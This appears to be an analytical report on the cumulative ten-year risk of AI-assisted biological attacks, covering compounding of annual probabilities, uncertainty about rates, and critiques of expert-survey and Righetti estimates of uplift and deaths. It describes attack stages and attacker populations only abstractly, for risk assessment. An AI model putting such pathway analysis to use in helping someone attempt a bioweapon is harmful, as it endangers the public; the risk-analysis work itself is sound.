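# Cumulative biological misuse risk from years of widely available near-frontier AI models

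## What does it mean for this risk to accumulate?

Biological misuse of AI means using an AI model to help make and release a harmful biological agent, such as a virus. Developers usually test for this risk one model at a time, around the date of release. But suppose that models useful in biology, though far from able to transform science or the economy, stay in wide use for ten years, many of them as files that anyone can download. Each year carries some chance, possibly tiny, that somebody uses a model to carry out an attack. Over a decade these chances add up, and the total risk depends on how many people try, how often they succeed, how much the models help, and what obstacles attackers face.

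In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world may contain many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning about AI and bioweapons for years.

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both a motive and the ability to act on it, and that in biology few people have both. The person able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and such people rarely want to kill strangers in huge numbers. Those who do want to usually lack the training and the patience. He names two exceptions: Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo,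 which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious biological agent, which he attributes to lack of ability. He thinks a model that could guide an average person through a long technical process, answering questions and correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give a virologist's skill to a disturbed loner who lacks a virologist's reasons to hold back.

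So far this is a claim about capability, and "sooner or later" adds a claim about time. Amodei would bet against an attack coming the instant one becomes widely possible, but he considers the chance "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" a serious risk.

Amodei's phrase "sooner or later" proves less than it seems to, because any event with a fixed yearly chance above zero will almost certainly happen given enough time. A yearly chance of one in a thousand gives about a 1 per cent probability of an attack within ten years, while one in twenty gives about 40 per cent. The phrase fits both cases, and Amodei gives no yearly figure to distinguish them.

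Amodei raises what he thinks is the best objection to his own view, which is that people may simply not try. A contagious agent may well infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims. Such an attack also does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and it takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals do not have. Amodei calls this flimsy protection. He argues that motives change, that ideologically committed terrorists will put in long effort, as the 9/11 hijackers did, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". That last step seems too quick, because if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the motive has to arise about a hundred times before a success becomes the expected result. His reply gives good reason to think some people will try, but it does not establish whether there will be enough attempts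 to matter within ten years.

### Which models, and what they add

Much of Amodei's essay concerns systems far stronger than today's, a "genius in everyone's pocket", but his biological argument doesn't depend on them. He judged that the models of early 2026, without safeguards, were probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. Models of about this strength are the ones that matter in a decade when AI does not transform science or the economy. A *near-frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is the best available or within about a year of it, but is far from able to transform science or the economy by itself.

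Such models are either closed or open-weight. People can use a *closed model* only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and refuse requests. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, pointed out in an October 2026 interview that developers can no longer enforce safety controls on an open-weight model after its release. This matters a great deal for a risk that runs over years, because a company can quickly change the rules of its own service but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

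General-purpose models are also distinct from *biological design tools*, which are AI models trained on biological data to design or predict proteins, genomes or other biological parts. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in Transformer, describes how little a layperson can do with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures. The reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, could barely follow the results page. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects specialised tools to become easier for laypeople to use as AI agents learn to run them and explain the output in ordinary language.

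*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the internet and other existing sources. When Anthropic first raised biological risks in 2023, sceptics answered that Google already supplied all the necessary information, which would mean that uplift was zero. Amodei disputes that it was ever zero, and says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Even if that is right, a very small chance of success would still be small after doubling or tripling. Uplift also differs between people. A *novice*, someone with little or no laboratory experience in biology, has more to learn from a model than an expert does, but can also make more mistakes that the model may not catch.

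### From intent to epidemic

An *attempt* is a serious effort to make and release a harmful biological agent, whether or not it succeeds. Asking a chatbot alarming questions does not count as an attempt.

An attempt begins with a motive strong enough to last. The person then needs to know what to make and how, and then needs materials, which may include DNA or RNA that companies make to order. (*Synthesis screening* is the checking of orders and customers by these companies.) The next stage is work in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people physically handle biological materials. The person may lack enough *tacit knowledge*, which is skill learned through practice or from a mentor that written instructions do not fully convey. If the work succeeds, the person still has to release the agent in a way that infects people. To cause an epidemic, the agent must then spread from them to others faster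 than health authorities can contain it. A failure at any stage ends the attempt unless the person can find the fault and try again.

A group can complete the early stages of an attack and still fail at a later one. Aum Shinrikyo produced enough sarin for a much larger attack than the one it carried out, and planned to disperse it as an aerosol. According to Transformer, the cult never worked out where and how to do so, and used a cruder method that killed 14 people. Sarin is a chemical and doesn't spread from person to person, but failing at the point of release would have set back a biological attack just as much.

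In an invented example, a person with a firm motive has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the five later stages (knowledge, materials, laboratory work, release and spread). The chance of getting through all five is about 3 per cent. If a model removes the knowledge barrier entirely, the overall chance doubles to about 6 per cent, but it can rise no further because the other four stages are as hard as before. If the model instead gives moderate help at every stage, raising the chance of passing each one from 50 to 75 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 24 per cent. Partial help at every stage can therefore increase the risk more than complete help at one. Real stages are not independent, as this calculation assumes, since someone good at one technical task is likely to be good at the next, but the comparison still holds.

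Tests of single stages of an attack are hard to turn into an estimate of yearly risk. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. She adds that researchers can hardly test the whole pathway, so they rely on snapshots of parts of it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than design and production, where most evaluations of AI models have concentrated.

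### A risk that grows with time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. The world faces a *state risk* for as long as it stays in a certain condition, so the risk grows with the time spent there. A *step risk* comes from going through a change. The world faces it once, and how long the change takes generally matters little. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of state risk. Unless someone deflects them, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen.

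*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and that risk accumulates over time. An operation carries a much larger risk over a few hours but, if it succeeds, gives the patient years of better health.

A decade of capable but not transformative models resembles an untreated illness. The capability persists because published files stay in circulation, and each year more people enter the sort of crisis or adopt the sort of belief that might lead them to misuse it. Nothing in the scenario ends the exposure. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help to counter new bioweapons, and he lists longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI among the possible drawbacks of a pause in AI development. He gives no figure for this, and where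 he models a more dangerous world, he doubles the death rate only as an illustration. His paper therefore supports the idea that time spent at this level adds risk, but it doesn't show how large the biological part of that risk is.

The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, where the step is the arrival of far more powerful systems. The biological risk discussed here can still accumulate, because it comes from remaining at a level short of those systems.

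*Annual risk* is the probability that a specified event happens in a given year, and *ten-year risk* is the probability that it happens at least once in ten years. When the annual risk is small and steady, the ten-year risk is slightly less than ten times as large. The risk accumulates because a longer period includes more years in which the event could happen. A year without an attack does not make the next one more dangerous, and after nine such years, only one year's risk remains in the decade. But anyone deciding on precautions is at the start of the decade and so faces the full ten-year risk.

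Because the risk accumulates each year, early precautions prevent more of it than late ones. If a small annual risk would otherwise stay level, a measure that halves it from the first year removes about half of the ten-year total, while the same measure introduced after five years removes about a quarter. The annual level of a state risk can also change during the decade, since models, defences and the number of people willing to attempt misuse can all change.

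### Attempts, epidemics and deaths

"The risk" may refer to the number of attempts per year, the number of epidemics per year, or the expected number of deaths per year. A *human-caused epidemic* is one started by deliberate or accidental release, and each study sets its own minimum number of deaths. The term includes laboratory accidents unrelated to terrorism or AI, so an estimate for all human-caused epidemics will exceed an estimate for AI-assisted attacks alone.

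Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two attempts a year worldwide and that one in a hundred starts an epidemic. That makes 0.02 epidemics a year, or one every fifty years on average. Suppose also that nine out of ten such epidemics kill 100,000 people and the tenth kills 10 million. The average epidemic then kills about 1.1 million people, and expected deaths are about 22,000 a year, though in nearly every year nobody would die. More than nine-tenths of the expected deaths come from the larger epidemics, which would happen once in five hundred years on average. An estimate of expected deaths therefore depends mostly on a kind of event that nobody has observed.

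The three quantities can also change independently. A faster vaccine may cut deaths without changing the number of attempts. If models embolden novices who then fail in the laboratory, attempts rise but epidemics hardly do. Helping a few skilled people could increase epidemics while barely changing the number of attempts. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Transformer describes as still the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern American history, count as one completed attack, five deaths and no epidemic. Anthropic's estimate that models may double or triple the likelihood of success applies once somebody tries, and does not cover how many people will try.

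No mass-casualty biological attack carried out with the help of AI is publicly known. Transformer wrote in late February 2026 that AI-enabled biological attacks had not happened. In October 2026, *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reported no public evidence that an AI agent had on its own started a bioweapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. The October statement is narrower because it leaves out people who use a model as an adviser. Neither statement can rule out failed attempts, which may never become known. Capable models have also been in wide use for only a few years. A period that short would probably pass without an attack if the annual risk were one in a thousand, and it would be almost as likely to do so if the risk were one in fifty.

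## How do annual probabilities combine over ten years?

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a median expert estimate of 1.5 per cent for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, assuming language models reach certain capabilities. If that risk holds every year, the ten-year risk is about 14 per cent, slightly less than the 15 per cent found by multiplying by ten. The exact figure is one minus the probability that no such epidemic happens in any of the ten years, or 1 − 0.985^10.

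If the annual risk is *p*, a year passes without an epidemic with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent, two quiet years in a row have probability (1 − *p*)^2, and ten have (1 − *p*)^10. The ten-year risk is whatever remains:

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

With *p* at 1.5 per cent, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.985^10, or 86.0 per cent, which leaves a ten-year risk of 14.0 per cent. The naive 15 per cent is really the expected number of epidemics, 0.15 per decade. A decade with two epidemics adds two to that count, but it is still only one decade in which an epidemic happened. (Counting at most one epidemic a year, the chance of exactly one in the decade is 13.1 per cent and the chance of two or more is 0.9 per cent.)

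The gap between simple addition and the true probability widens over longer periods. *100-Year Flood*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) handout (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010), gives the example of a house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, its chance of flooding at least once is 26 per cent, while simple addition would give 30 per cent. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* considers ground shaking that has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in 50 years. Simple addition would give 100 per cent over 500 years, but USGS puts the chance at about 63 per cent, and the exact formula gives 65 per cent.

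The formula extends easily to an annual risk that changes from year to year. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, write the chance of surviving a series of periods as a product with one factor per period. Each factor is one minus the chance of the event in that period, given that it has not happened before. For ten years:

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

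When each *p* is small, 1 − *p* is very close to *e*^(−*p*), and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The ten-year risk is therefore approximately 1 − *e*^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the ten annual risks. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* describes the continuous version of this sum, the cumulative hazard, as the accumulated risk. At a constant 1.5 per cent a year, *S* is 0.15 and the approximation gives 13.9 per cent. The order of the years makes no difference, so five years at 0.5 per cent and five at 2.5 per cent come to 14.1 per cent whichever five come first.

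Risks from separate sources add up in the same way. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard disks, covers drives that have several independent ways to fail and stop working at the first failure. In that case, the failure rates add. Likewise, if lone attackers contributed 1.0 per cent a year and organised groups 0.5 per cent, and the two were independent, the combined annual risk would be just under 1.5 per cent.

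Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies this arithmetic to the misuse of biotechnology. He supposes that *E* people or groups can each end civilisation, and that each does so with probability *P* in any year. Civilisation then survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the chance that it has ended reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. The risk depends on *E* × *P*, so it stays about the same if there are a thousand times as many capable people and each is a thousand times less likely to act. If *E* × *P* were 1.5 per cent, the chance would reach one half after about 46 years.

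### When nobody knows the annual risk

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, which we have so far taken as given. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 1.0 per cent annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group, if AI systems can provide a specified level of laboratory and operational help and nobody adds further safeguards. His 90 per cent range runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Compounded over ten years, the low end gives 1.5 per cent, the central figure 9.6 per cent and the high end 75 per cent. Averaging the annual probabilities before compounding them is the wrong way to get a single ten-year figure from this range.

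When the annual risk is uncertain but constant, compounding its average overstates the ten-year risk. Suppose somebody is 90 per cent confident that the annual risk is 0.1 per cent and assigns the other 10 per cent to a risk of 14.1 per cent. The average annual risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 14.1, or 1.5 per cent. Over ten years, the risk is 1.0 per cent if the low rate is true and 78.1 per cent if the high one is. Weighted by confidence, these average 8.7 per cent. Compounding the 1.5 per cent average instead gives 14.0 per cent, more than 1.5 times as high.

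Averaging the rates first overstates the risk because some decades have several epidemics. Under the high rate, the expected number of epidemics in ten years is 1.41, but the chance of at least one cannot exceed 100 per cent. Averaging the rates treats the extra epidemics in the dangerous case as if they would happen in decades of the safe case that would otherwise have none. A graph of ten-year risk against annual risk flattens as it rises, so the average of two points on the curve lies below the curve (an instance of Jensen's inequality). The hard-disk study gives the corresponding rule for a mixture of drives from groups with different failure rates, which is to average the groups' survival probabilities before working out any combined failure rate.

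How much uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the ten-year risk depends on how much probability is given to high rates. In an absurdly extreme case, a 1.5 per cent chance that an epidemic happens every year and a 98.5 per cent chance that none ever does average 1.5 per cent a year, but the ten-year risk is only 1.5 per cent. Less extreme uncertainty changes the ten-year risk little. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied a reward that might be lost at a constant but unknown rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that his method weights each possible rate by its probability, and that for one smooth spread of rates with average *k*, the chance of surviving *t* years is exactly 1/(1 + *kt*). With *k* at 1.5 per cent, the ten-year risk is 13.0 per cent, about one percentage point lower than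 if the rate were known to be 1.5 per cent.

Compounding an average annual probability over many years can overstate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) took an annual probability of 1.17 per cent from a survey of expert predictions and models, compounded it over 75 years and got nearly 60 per cent. That is too high if 1.17 per cent is the forecasters' average and their disagreement reflects real uncertainty about a rate that persists from year to year. A commenter on the EA Forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* suspected that many published long-range estimates are too high for the same reason, because they are short-range estimates projected forward.

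When everyone has the same *P* but the observer doesn't know its value, that uncertainty raises the average chance of survival. Sotos wrongly claims that letting *P* vary around its average can only lower the chance of survival, and offers as proof a single capable person who is certain to act. That proof applies when *P* differs between people who all exist at once, because one determined attacker is enough.

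The 1.5 per cent from the expert survey is a median, which can be far below the average when a few possibilities are very bad. In the two-rate example, the median annual risk is 0.1 per cent, which compounds to 1.0 per cent over ten years, far below the example's actual ten-year risk of 8.7 per cent. A known annual risk of 1.5 per cent does give a ten-year risk of 14.0 per cent, but an expert whose median annual estimate is 1.5 per cent could reasonably put the ten-year risk higher or lower.

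### What a quiet decade would show

Each year without an epidemic is evidence for the lower rate. The probability of ten years without one is 21.9 per cent under the high rate and 99.0 per cent under the low rate. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting confidence in each rate by these probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. After ten such years, confidence in the high rate falls from 10 to 2.4 per cent, which also lowers the expected annual risk.

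| Quiet years so far | Confidence in the high rate | Expected risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.44% |

Only the observer's estimate changes in this table. Each of the two possible rates is constant, so the actual risk does not fall. Demographers and engineers are familiar with this pattern. In a fleet of hard disks, the weak ones fail first, so the failure rate among the survivors falls even though no disk improves. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) states that overall survival data cannot separate this sorting effect from a real decline in each individual's risk. A quiet decade is ambiguous in the same way, because the annual risk may have been low throughout or defences may have reduced it.

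Without a prior estimate of the annual risk, ten years without an event are only weak evidence that it is low. At an annual risk of 26 per cent, ten such years would still occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the record alone rules out only annual risks above roughly that level with 95 per cent confidence. The fall to 0.44 per cent in the table depends a good deal on the initial 90 per cent confidence in the low rate.

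The larger problem is that AI models keep changing, so a quiet year with weak models is poor evidence about the risk from strong ones. Suppose that under the dangerous hypothesis the annual risk is instead 0.1 per cent for seven years and 14.1 per cent from the eighth, when models pass some threshold. The first seven quiet years are then equally likely under both hypotheses, so only the last three help distinguish them. After ten quiet years, confidence in the dangerous hypothesis is still 6.6 per cent, and the expected risk for the next year is about 1.0 per cent, more than twice the figure in the table.

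If the danger grows gradually, the estimate can fall for a while even as the danger rises. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyzes a mixture of two groups, one with a constant hazard and one with a hazard that climbs from zero. The overall hazard always falls at first, as members of the constant-hazard group drop out, and rises later. Similarly, an observer unsure whether the danger is steady or growing could become less worried during the early quiet years, when a growing danger would be building up.

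Hydrologists have the same difficulty, even with far better data. Holmes and Dinicola show that the first 20 years of records for the Cedar River in Iowa give a quite different estimate of the "100-year flood" than the full record from 1903 to 2008. Flood risk can also change, as it did when dams made floods smaller on the Green River in Washington State and urban development made them larger on Boneyard Creek in Illinois. Records from before such changes describe conditions that no longer exist. Each new generation of AI models may similarly make earlier data on biological misuse outdated.

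### When one attack changes the next

The formulas above treat the years as independent once the annual risks are fixed, but attacks by people may not be independent. A successful attack could inspire imitators by showing that it can be done, or it could push governments and companies to adopt defences they had put off.

If only a first epidemic can inspire imitators, imitation cannot change the chance that a first epidemic happens. USGS makes a similar point about aftershocks. It removes them from the earthquake record before estimating the rate of main shocks, and notes that this hardly alters the probability of a period with no earthquakes, because aftershocks do not occur without a main shock.

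With a constant annual risk of 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is 14.0 per cent, and the expected number is 0.15. If the first epidemic tripled the annual risk for the rest of the decade, the expected number would rise to about 0.17. If it instead prompted defences that halved the annual risk, the expected number would fall to about 0.145. The chance of at least one epidemic would stay the same in both cases, because the annual risk changes only after the first. The effects on the expected number are small because a first epidemic is unlikely and would, on average, arrive with only half of the decade left. They would be much larger at a higher starting risk.

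Unlike successes, failed attempts can come before any epidemic, so they can affect the chance of a first one. A widely reported failure might raise that chance by teaching others what to avoid, or lower it by frightening DNA suppliers into stricter checks. Sotos leaves these effects out of his model. A ten-year risk calculated by treating the years as independent therefore needs adjusting for publicized failures, even when it needs no adjustment for imitation of successes.

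Years can also seem linked when no attack influences another. In the two-rate example, an epidemic in the first year would raise confidence in the high rate from 10 to 94 per cent, and the expected risk for the next year from 1.5 to about 13 per cent. The estimate would rise only because the attack was strong evidence that the rate had been high all along.

A long period without an attack does not make one overdue. *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps*, from USGS, compares models that ignore the time since the last earthquake with renewal models, which take it into account. Renewal models make sense for earthquakes because strain builds up along a fault. Biological misuse has no obvious equivalent to that strain, unless a quiet period leads people to neglect their defences.

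### At least one epidemic, or expected deaths

Sotos's model stops at the first event because extinction can happen only once. Most epidemics, however, could be followed by others. After one that kills 100,000 people, or even several million, the AI models still exist, and so do people who might misuse them. In the survival-analysis textbook, a hazard function describes the arrival of a single event, and an intensity function describes a sequence of events.

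The difference between the chance of at least one epidemic and the expected number of epidemics is clearest at high annual rates. At an annual risk of 14.1 per cent, the chance of at least one epidemic is 78 per cent after ten years and 95 per cent after twenty, an increase of only 17 percentage points. Over the same period, the expected number of epidemics doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. Expected deaths also double if the average toll stays the same, so the small rise in the chance of at least one epidemic understates the harm expected in the second decade.

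Uncertainty about the rate does no harm to expected deaths, which are simply the sum of the annual risks times the average toll. With an average toll of one million, a known annual risk of 1.5 per cent and the two-rate example both give 0.15 epidemics and 150,000 expected deaths per decade. The difference lies in how the deaths are distributed. With the known rate, an epidemic happens in 14.0 per cent of decades and seldom has a successor. With the unknown rate, only 8.7 per cent of decades have one, but those that do have 1.7 on average. Averaging the annual estimates is therefore correct for expected deaths and wrong for the chance of at least one epidemic. (It also assumes that the toll doesn't depend on which rate is true. If a world with more attacks also had deadlier ones, expected deaths would be higher.)

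The sum does require a reliable average death toll, which is hard to estimate when tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose that epidemics come in four sizes, killing 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million people, and that each size is one-fifth as common as the size below it. About 80 per cent of epidemics are then of the smallest size and fewer than 1 per cent are of the largest. But each size kills ten times as many people as the one below, so it contributes twice as many expected deaths. The average toll is about 1.2 million, and more than half of it comes from the largest size. Leaving that size out lowers the average to about 560,000.

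Righetti's estimates combine both uncertainties. He estimates that an epidemic that takes off would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. For his scenario of advanced AI help, he estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90 per cent range from 1,200 to 305,000, a ratio of about 250. Observing more years will not quickly narrow the upper end of such a range, because the largest epidemics are so rare. With the four sizes above and an annual risk of 1.5 per cent, they would occur about once in 10,000 years, and a century of records would almost certainly contain none.

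## What annual figures have been proposed, and how were they reached?

The expert survey's 1.5 per cent and Righetti's 1.0 per cent are both estimates for a world in which AI models have certain capabilities. Both rest on judgement, since no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic of the size in question. The surveyed experts gave a probability directly, while Righetti split an attack into stages, estimated the probability of each and multiplied them. The two figures also cover different events, so they would differ somewhat even if everyone agreed about the facts.

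### Asking experts directly

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the expert survey in 2025. Its paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. FRI then asked how their estimates would change in each of thirteen scenarios where AI models had shown a specified capability by early 2026.

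The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if a model matched a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other capabilities led to similar increases. For example, the median was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

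The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. FRI's chart gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each median, but that interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, which is a poor guide to how much they disagreed. The disagreement is clearer in the same panel's answers to related questions, which Righetti used. Estimates of how likely a person is to succeed in the laboratory differed by several orders of magnitude, even with the most extreme answers left out. Answers on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic fell into two opposed clusters, so the median there describes hardly anybody's view.

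Most participants expected models to match the top virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts' estimate for the present may not be 1.5 per cent. A forecaster who thinks a capability is years away will take its arrival by early 2026 as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general, and some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent may reflect that. After learning that o3 had passed, the same forecaster could decide that the test was easier than it looked and a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. FRI's summary of the study does not include new forecasts from the panel after the o3 result.

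### Righetti's model, stage by stage

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimated the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years and is caused by one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His death threshold is a tenth of FRI's, so he would count an attack by a loner that killed 50,000 people, while FRI would not. Unlike FRI, he excludes attacks by states, however many people they kill.

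Righetti divides potential attackers into people with a doctorate in wet-lab biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The table gives his central estimates for today before the arrow and for a world with advanced AI help after it.

| | Biologists with a doctorate | Science graduates | Others |
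|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would then overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release would become an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The population figures have the firmest basis. To estimate the number of biologists, he starts with about 2,600 new American doctorates a year and multiplies by 16, the number of working-age year-groups adjusted for fewer such degrees in the past. He keeps the 60 per cent who could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is just under 90,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private data.

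Laboratory success depends partly on persistence. Righetti draws on past terrorist plots and the FRI panel to assume that, of those who work on such a project for a month, 32 per cent would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Combining these shares with the panel's estimates of success after each length of time gives an overall success rate of about 11 per cent for biologists and 1 per cent for science graduates. A separate assessment by twelve experts had put the rate at 55 to 75 per cent for skilled people and 0 to 5 per cent for novices. Righetti's figure of 20 per cent for biologists is a compromise between these estimates, which differ by a factor of five or more.

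By the panel's figures, 63 per cent of successes among science graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. A model that helped only the most persistent would therefore help few people. Most would give up after three to six months, so a model would have to help people succeed within that time to raise the overall rate by much.

The next parameter covers obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the agent. The body of Righetti's report defines it as a *success* rate and estimates it at 65 per cent for biologists, whose work would attract less suspicion, and 26 per cent for each of the other two groups. His summary table instead gives 67 and 33 per cent and labels these as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make a trained biologist twice as likely as an amateur to be stopped. His later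 figures confirm that the parameter is a success rate, since 33,000 biologists able to make a virus become 22,000 able to carry out the whole attack, about two-thirds.

The mislabelling barely changes the total risk but greatly changes the share attributed to biologists. With the central values in the table above, biologists account for about three-quarters of today's risk. If the percentages were failure rates, biologists would account for less than two-fifths, and the total would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17 per cent.

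Evidence for this success rate is indirect. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents got them (21 per cent). If the practical side is treated as four hard tasks, each with a 30 per cent chance of failure, the chance of completing all four is about 24 per cent. Righetti raises the estimate because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable. It is unclear by how much, since he gives 50 per cent for the less trained groups in his text but uses 26 per cent in his table.

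The yearly rates of attempts are guesses informed by rare events such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, and little evidence supports them. The 20 per cent chance that a release becomes an epidemic is the rounded product of three judgements: a 40 per cent chance that known designs could cause one, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. Righetti withholds much of his reasoning here because it is sensitive, so readers cannot check it as they can the population figures.

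Righetti bases the last parameter, a death toll of 2.5 million, on natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### What changes with advanced AI help

The higher estimates assume that AI has passed two thresholds. The first is raising the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points in a controlled trial. The second is helping them write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In 2023, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

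The number of people who could carry out an attack then rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, because biologists account for most of today's risk and their chance of laboratory success merely doubles. Science graduates become the main source of risk, accounting for about 60 per cent of the total on the central values.

Righetti keeps the practical success rate the same at the second threshold, which concerns planning. He reasons that AI would help people with the practical side, but those who then get through the laboratory stage would be less exceptional than before, so the two effects would roughly cancel. He also doubles the rate at which people outside the biologist group would try, assuming that better odds would attract more of them. No laboratory trial could test that assumption, and if willingness stayed at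 today's level, the central values would give about 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.1.

In another scenario, AI also helps find new viruses with epidemic potential. The annual risk rises only slightly further, to 1.3 per cent, but the typical epidemic is so much deadlier that expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, compared with 14,000 in the first scenario and 2,000 today.

### Why the stages do not multiply to the totals

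Multiplying the figures in Righetti's summary table gives higher results than he reports. For today, it gives about 152,000 people capable of an attack and 4,300 deaths a year, while he reports 89,000 and 2,000. With advanced AI help, it gives an annual risk of 1.4 per cent and 34,000 deaths a year, while he reports 1.05 per cent and 14,000.

Rounding explains part of the difference. The summary table rounds the laboratory success rate of the least trained group from 0.05 up to 0.1 per cent, which doubles the number of capable people in that group. The table also gives a practical success rate of 33 per cent, while the body text gives 26 per cent. With the values from the body text, the annual risks are 0.15 and 1.1 per cent, close to the published ones.

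The remaining differences come from how Righetti handles uncertainty. He gave each parameter a range and used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating the process 100,000 times. His headline figures are medians of the results, and the medians of lopsided quantities do not generally sum to the median of their total. For example, if two groups are each equally likely to contribute 0.1, 0.3 or 3 per cent a year, each group's median is 0.3 per cent, and the medians sum to 0.6 per cent. But the median of the nine possible totals is 3.1 per cent, because there is a better than even chance that at least one group is at its high value. Righetti's figures show the same effect. The yearly chances of an attack from his three groups are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, which sum to 0.5 per cent, but the simulated total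 is about 1 per cent.

The estimate of deaths multiplies a median risk by a toll of 2.5 million, which is closer to an average than to a median, so the result is well above the median number of deaths. If the range from 100,000 to 10 million describes a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten), the median toll is 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million.

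The estimates of 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 with advanced AI help are each the median of many simulations. Somebody weighing the cost of a safeguard would normally want the average, which gives the worst cases their full weight. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, the average is about four times the median, or around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year.

### What the reviewers changed

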